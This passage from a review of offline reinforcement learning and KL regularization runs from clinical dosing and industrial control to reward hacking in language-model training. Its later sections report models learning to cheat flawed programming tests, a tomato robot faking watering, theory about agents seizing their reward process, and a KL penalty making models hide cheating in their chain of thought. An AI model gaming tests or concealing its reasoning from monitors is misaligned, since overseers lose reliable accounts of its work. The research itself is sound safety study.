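Patients treated by CQL spent about 2.4 hours a day with low blood sugar, compared with 39 minutes for TD3+BC. TD3+BC reduced time with both high and low blood sugar relative to the logged controller, while BCQ's reported improvements did not include time with low blood sugar. Tuning was limited, so CQL might do better with other settings, but the result counts against choosing a method by how conservative it is in theory. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* preferred CQL to BCQ and TD3+BC partly because insulin has a narrow margin between helpful and harmful doses.

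Some developers also add explicit limits. *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* describes a CQL sedation policy that caps the dose of each drug and how much it can change every five minutes. If the data are too sparse or the critics' estimates differ too much, the system makes no recommendation and shows the clinician what information is missing. These rules cover hazards doctors already know about and apply whatever the critic estimates.

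In the chemical industry, people still run most start-ups and product changes by hand, even in plants where routine operation is automated, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026). In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) simulated these tasks in a reactor that makes a polymer. The reaction releases heat and can run out of control above about 365 K, which is close to the target temperatures of 350 and 355 K.

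The logs came from standard industrial controllers with randomly chosen settings, with 100 runs of 100 hours for each task. Some controllers were too slow to reach the target, and aggressive ones could cause a runaway. The researchers trained a clone and an IQL policy, and tested each with and without a correction step. The correction uses a network $\hat c(s,a)$ that predicts how far the temperature and polymer concentration will be from their targets. It shifts each action in the direction that lowers this cost:

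$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\nabla_a \hat c(s,a),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The network is *convex* in the action, which means that its cost surface is bowl-shaped and has no misleading local dips. It predicted costs less accurately than an ordinary network (an average error of 2.20 against 0.47), but its corrections controlled the reactor more reliably.

Scores below run from 0 for the worst logged run to 100 for the best. "Down" and "up" refer to the polymer concentration.

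| Policy | Start-up | Change down | Change up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged controllers, average | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Clone | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Clone with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| IQL | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| IQL with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The clone did badly on the last task because it copied the sluggish controllers that were common in the log. IQL used the same data but favored the better actions. The correction mainly helped IQL's worst runs. At start-up, it lowered the average score slightly but raised the lowest from 72.7 to 81.1, which is a good trade if bad runs are dangerous.

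These results are strong evidence that offline learning can improve on mediocre controllers, but weaker evidence that staying close to the logged data prevents accidents. Durkin and colleagues did not compare IQL with an unconstrained learner, and their scores combine speed, accuracy and a runaway penalty. The correction also has no term to keep it close to the logged data. A convex cost suits a reactor with one best setting, but not the fallen branch in the road, because it can't be higher for steering straight ahead than for both steering left and steering right.

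### Power plants and cooling systems

The evidence from running equipment is more realistic but harder to interpret. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe a system for making coal-fired power plants burn fuel more efficiently, which they deployed at four plants in China. They trained it on one to two years of operating data from more than 800 sensors. The system learns a model of the plant and discards predictions that change too much when the model's inputs change slightly. It also lowers the reward for predicted situations that are rare in the operating data and uses a cost critic for violations such as wrong pressures and temperatures. Any safety in operation therefore can't be credited only to staying close to the logged behavior.

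In the published tests at one plant, human operators followed the recommendations for 1 to 1.5 hours at each of three levels of power output. Combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48%. These gains are useful because such plants already reach 90–94% efficiency, and the researchers report safe operation at all four plants. But these were before-and-after tests, so other changes during the tests could have contributed to the gains. The operators also made every adjustment themselves, so they could have rejected a bad one.

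*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), from DeepMind and Google, reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two buildings. It lists learning from offline data, evaluation and meeting constraints among the main difficulties. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), describes a controller that first imitated past behavior and then had its unsafe actions corrected. This controller had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on penalties in the reward, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of imitation from that of correction.

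*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest test. In more than 2,000 hours of experiments at a working data center, the system cut cooling energy by 14–21% without violating any safety limit. This is much better evidence than an estimate from logged data because the policy controlled real equipment, but it can't rule out rare failures. If violations occur independently, 2,000 hours without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about one every 28 days.

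## Does the same idea keep language-model agents safe?

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model to predict text that people wrote. They then often continue with reinforcement learning, where the reward comes from a second model trained on human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), typically maximizes

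$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model as it was before this stage. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers include the penalty because a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The objective is the same as in KL-regularized offline learning, with $\beta$ as the price per nat and the reference model in place of the behavior policy.

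Unlike offline learning, the training usually samples new responses from the current model and scores them. This provides the correction that the passive Hopper agent lacked, but the scores come from the same reward, so new samples can't correct a mistake in the reward itself.

The other difference is that the reference policy is a learned imitation of people, whereas an offline log records what people actually did. Like a smooth model fitted to a log, the reference model gives every token some probability, so a KL penalty strictly rules out almost nothing.

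### Close to the imitation, far from the people

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty that keeps an agent close to a model imitating people can fail even if those people are completely trustworthy. Some premises of their argument are much better supported than others.

The first concerns how KL divergences combine. Let $\pi_T$ be the trusted people's policy. Training the imitator keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ small, and the penalty keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ small. But the divergence that matters for safety is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_T)$. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third without being close to each other. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches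 them. The imitator's error is only 0.01 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

The second premise is that an imitator can't rule out much in situations it has never seen. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator, written $\xi$, that considers every computer program that could be generating the people's actions. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, and programs that predict badly lose weight. The proof of their Theorem 1 then goes roughly as follows:

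1. Take any program that predicts the people's actions.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event $E$ happens for the first time, and pursues reward from then on.
3. If the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer, its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first.
4. Until $E$ happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them.

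When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore gives reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. A policy that switches to this behavior pays at most $\Delta$ bits of divergence for the rest of its existence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\xi) \le \Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big).$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the reward-based objective, and $v$ is a target just below the best achievable value. The last term describes $v$ multiplied by the imitator's probability for the history $h$. The small constant $d$ is for the code that searches for a good policy.

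This is why simple strategies can have a low KL divergence. A program that maximizes a number is much shorter than one that imitates a particular person. If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, the total KL divergence would be 69 nats. Even a limit averaging 0.001 nats per token allows 100 nats over 100,000 tokens, which is more than enough.

More training data helps very little. As the data grow, simple events that have never happened become rarer, so $K(E)$ rises. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

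The last premise is that obtaining nearly maximal reward is harmful. The paper's example is an agent that secures maximal reward permanently by taking control of the process that sets it. The theorem doesn't prove this premise, which depends on the reward and on what the agent can do. It also shows only that a reward-seeking policy with a small regularization penalty exists, and training may not find that policy.

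None of this justifies replacing KL with a gentler measure. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed reward, even when the reference is perfect.

### The teacher that stopped talking

To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, played the student and was also the agent's reference model. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive each student reply was. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

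The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a policy whose total divergence over a conversation can't exceed a set limit. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10 nats, then discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

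With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fits more replies, and so more reward, into the 256 tokens. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. Once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same strategy with moderate success.

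GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the first policy named.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex and unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A policy within 10 nats of Mixtral is probably more than 10 nats from real teachers. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, a policy that always stayed silent would be within 10 nats of real teachers only if they stayed silent in at least one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find that rate implausible, because it would mean teachers repeatedly ignoring a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you."

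They also made the conversations longer without raising the total divergence budget, which lowers the average divergence per token. Silence became more common with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about equally common with 10. Low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a model behaves like its reference, and they recommend that developers track total divergence.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, with only a small regularization penalty. The resulting teacher was rude but not dangerous. The pattern it learned, silence, is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the link between simplicity and reward-seeking remains untested. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that their ideal imitator is an unrealistic algorithm.

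### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy they propose is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns:

$$\nu_\alpha(a|h) = \min_{\nu\in M_\alpha}\nu(a|h).$$

Suppose one model assigns a 95% probability to a teacher replying and 5% to the teacher staying silent, while another assigns 100% to a reply. The minimum is 95% for replying and zero for silence. With the remaining 5% probability, the imitator asks a person what to do.

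If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the people, which solves the triangle problem. Cohen and colleagues summarize the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An action that people never take gets zero probability and stays ruled out.

The true model stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the threshold $\alpha$ for including models is below $\delta$ times the true model's starting weight. For something as complicated as a person, that weight could be tiny. The set would then have to be huge, and any model in it could block an action. Requests for help become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubed probability of asking is finite, but they could still be common early on.

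Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. An ensemble of language models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend using one where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might overlook the same possibility. They also expect the approach to limit how far an agent can surpass people.

### Penalizing the situations a policy reaches

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) keeps the reference policy but changes what the penalty measures. The paper calls a reward a *proxy* if it correlates with the true objective in the situations that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true objective.

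In one traffic simulator, a few automated cars drive among human drivers, and the proxy reward is average speed. In normal traffic, higher speeds mean shorter commutes. But a policy trained only to maximize average speed blocks the on-ramps, so cars already on the highway move quickly and the rest never get on.

Their main theorem bounds the true improvement from below. Let $G$ be the policy's gain in true reward over the reference and $\tilde G$ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two rewards,

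$$G \ge \frac1\rho\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right).$$

The theorem uses the chi-squared divergence, which also appears in CQL's bound, to compare *occupancy measures* $\mu$, which describe how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Suppose the divergence is 1 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation, the most that a divergence of 1 allows. The guaranteed true gain is then 0.63 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.9, and 0.27 if it is 0.5. If the proxy gain is instead 0.8 standard deviations and the correlation is 0.5, the bound is negative and does not guarantee any improvement.

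Occupancy matters because small changes in action can add up. In a diabetes simulator whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin, a policy can give slightly less insulin each time. Its action probabilities stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a general guarantee like theirs is impossible for almost every penalty on action probabilities.

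Chi-squared also penalizes unusual behavior much more heavily than KL does. If a policy makes some state-action pair 100 times more common than the reference does, the penalty per visit is about 4.6 under KL and 99 under chi-squared.

They tested these penalties in five environments. The other three were a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out political costs, a language model whose proxy is a small reward model and whose stand-in for the true reward is a larger one, and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes and can make them all look watered by standing in a sprinkler. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

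| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
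| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one, which is strong evidence that staying close to a decent reference limits reward hacking. Penalizing differences in occupancy instead of actions made the largest difference in the glucose task, where action penalties gave no improvement over the reference. In the pandemic task, all the penalized policies performed far worse than a policy trained on the true reward. The results use the best penalty weight for each method, which a developer without the true reward couldn't identify.

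For the language model, the difference between KL and chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The two kinds of occupancy penalty don't apply to it, because a chatbot that gives one response and stops has no later states. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, but they did not test such agents. One unusual command might put an agent in a state where ordinary commands do damage, and a penalty on actions would apply only to the unusual command.

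### When no penalty weight works

Using a penalty of this kind assumes that hacking takes a policy further from the reference than honest improvement does. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this assumption in four small grid worlds. In one, an agent should push a box upward, but a faulty cell gives 5 points each time the agent presses it, and the highest-scoring way to use it moves the box down.

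For each world they trained three policies: a safe one that they then froze, one that learned from the faulty reward and hacked it, and one that learned from the true reward. They scored each policy by its observed reward minus $\lambda$ times its occupancy divergence from the frozen policy, and checked whether the desired policy scored highest for any $\lambda$.

Suppose the frozen policy earns an observed reward of 10, the desired one earns 14 at a divergence of 2, and the hacking one earns 30 at a divergence of 3. The desired policy beats the frozen one only if $\lambda$ is below 2, and beats the hacking one only if $\lambda$ is above 16, so no weight makes it beat both. If the hacking policy earns more observed reward than the desired one and is no further from the frozen policy, no weight can make the desired policy beat it.

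The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed. The researchers turned the learned values into policies in two ways. A "soft" policy chooses higher-valued actions more often, and a "greedy" policy takes the highest-valued action except for the 5% of choices it makes at random.

| Policy and divergence | Box | Supervisor | Tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
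| Soft, chi-squared (square root) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy, chi-squared (square root) | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

This is a serious problem for the idea that tuning the penalty is enough to stop hacking. But the test only ranks finished policies and doesn't train any with the penalty. Training could produce a fourth policy that is better than the frozen one but not ideal, as happened in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato task. Their theorem also certifies only some improvements over the reference policy and doesn't guarantee finding the best one.

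Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no reference policy. Before learning from a surprising experience, the agent predicts how it would behave with and without the update, and discards the experience if the update would make its behavior worse according to its current value estimates. This performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all four worlds. The method needs initial data free of reward hacking, so someone still has to supply the safety information.

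### How much of the penalty remains

We can no longer assume that all cutting-edge language models use KL regularization to a predictive model. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they all did, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the penalty as optional in training where a program checks the answers, which is now a standard way to train reasoning models.

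Several recent projects set the penalty to zero. *DeepTool* (2026) does so for a model that reasons with tools, and *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for agents that act over many turns. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) does so because the reference model didn't fit in the memory of two graphics processors alongside the policy. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) turns the penalty off even though the aim of the training is safety.

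Other papers keep the penalty. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which tries to stop agents from overusing tools, includes it in its objective. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a leading open-weight model, varies its strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles images and text learned to reason faster at first without the penalty, but its reasoning later declined, and it did worse on general tests throughout.

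A third approach is to keep the penalty but update the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy so the model can keep improving. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), such resets worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time.

However, resetting the reference policy between training stages greatly weakens the limit on rare harms. Suppose a bad action starts with a probability of 0.1%, and each of four stages multiplies that by five, bringing it to 62.5%. The final policy's KL divergence from the original reference is then at least 3.7 nats, but the divergences measured at each stage from a reset reference can add up to as little as 0.8 nats.

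Most of these recipes also clip each update, which discourages large changes to a token's probability in a single step. But clipping compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so it slows the model's drift from the original reference without limiting how far the model eventually drifts.

### Measured effects on unsafe behavior

The most optimistic evidence comes from *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), which used five sets of harmful requests to compare models before and after training on mathematics or code. The share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, but rose by about 25 points after supervised training on worked solutions.

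The paper explains this with a theorem about the KL-regularized optimum. For a given prompt, safety changes only to the extent that correct answers tend to be safer or less safe than incorrect ones. If correctness and safety are independent, safety doesn't change.

The penalty itself probably did little to keep the models safe. For the models they trained themselves, Cho and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.0001 or 0.001. At 0.001, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a certainly correct answer over a certainly wrong one by $e^{1000}$, so the penalty barely restrains the policy. They didn't train a model without the penalty for comparison. More likely, the models stayed safe because training on mathematics problems doesn't reward helping with harmful requests. The averages also obscure exceptions, such as their 32-billion-parameter model, whose rate of harmful responses on the largest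 set rose from 9.9% to 15.7%.

A KL penalty applies only to the prompts used in training, so it doesn't directly limit how a model trained on mathematics answers a request for a weapon. Safety seems to depend a lot on what the training rewards. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OLMo 3, a model family with a public training recipe. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of harmful requests on one benchmark. Among the "RL-Zero" versions, the rate was 10.3% for the one trained to follow instructions, 35.1% for the one trained on mathematics and 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. These versions differ in both data and objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any penalty.

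The most direct test varied the penalty while models had an opportunity to cheat. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute gave four open models very hard programming problems with flawed tests. The instructions described three ways to fool the tests and asked the models not to use them. With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0, 0.005 or 0.02, all four models learned to cheat at most settings, and a lower penalty made them learn faster.

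The penalty did so little because, by a rough calculation, it was much smaller than the reward for cheating. Suppose the reference model would cheat in one attempt out of 1,000. A model that cheats every time then diverges from the reference by 6.9 nats, which is a penalty of 0.14 points at a $\beta$ of 0.02, while the reward for passing the tests is 4 points. For the penalty to outweigh that reward, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.6, which would also discourage honest solutions that the reference rarely finds.

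Golechha, Black and Bloom followed this up in June 2026 with *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which developers often monitor for signs of bad intent. In three pairs of runs that differed only in the penalty, the model learned to cheat either way. Its reasoning usually mentioned the cheating when there was no penalty, but with the penalty it more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a cheat.

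Their explanation is that the reward depends only on the submitted code, while the penalty also covers the reasoning. The cheats were easy enough to find without written reasoning, so the penalty pulled the reasoning back toward the reference model's normal style without lowering the reward, even though it made up only 2–3% of the training loss. Applying the penalty only to the submitted code roughly halved the mismatch, and adding a small separate penalty for mismatched reasoning removed it.

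The models that cheated openly did worse on separate tests of misaligned behavior, so the KL penalty may have limited how far the cheating generalized while making it harder to detect. Golechha and colleagues studied only three simple cheats and call the work preliminary. They don't know how common the problem is in commercial models, because leading companies don't disclose whether they use a KL penalty.
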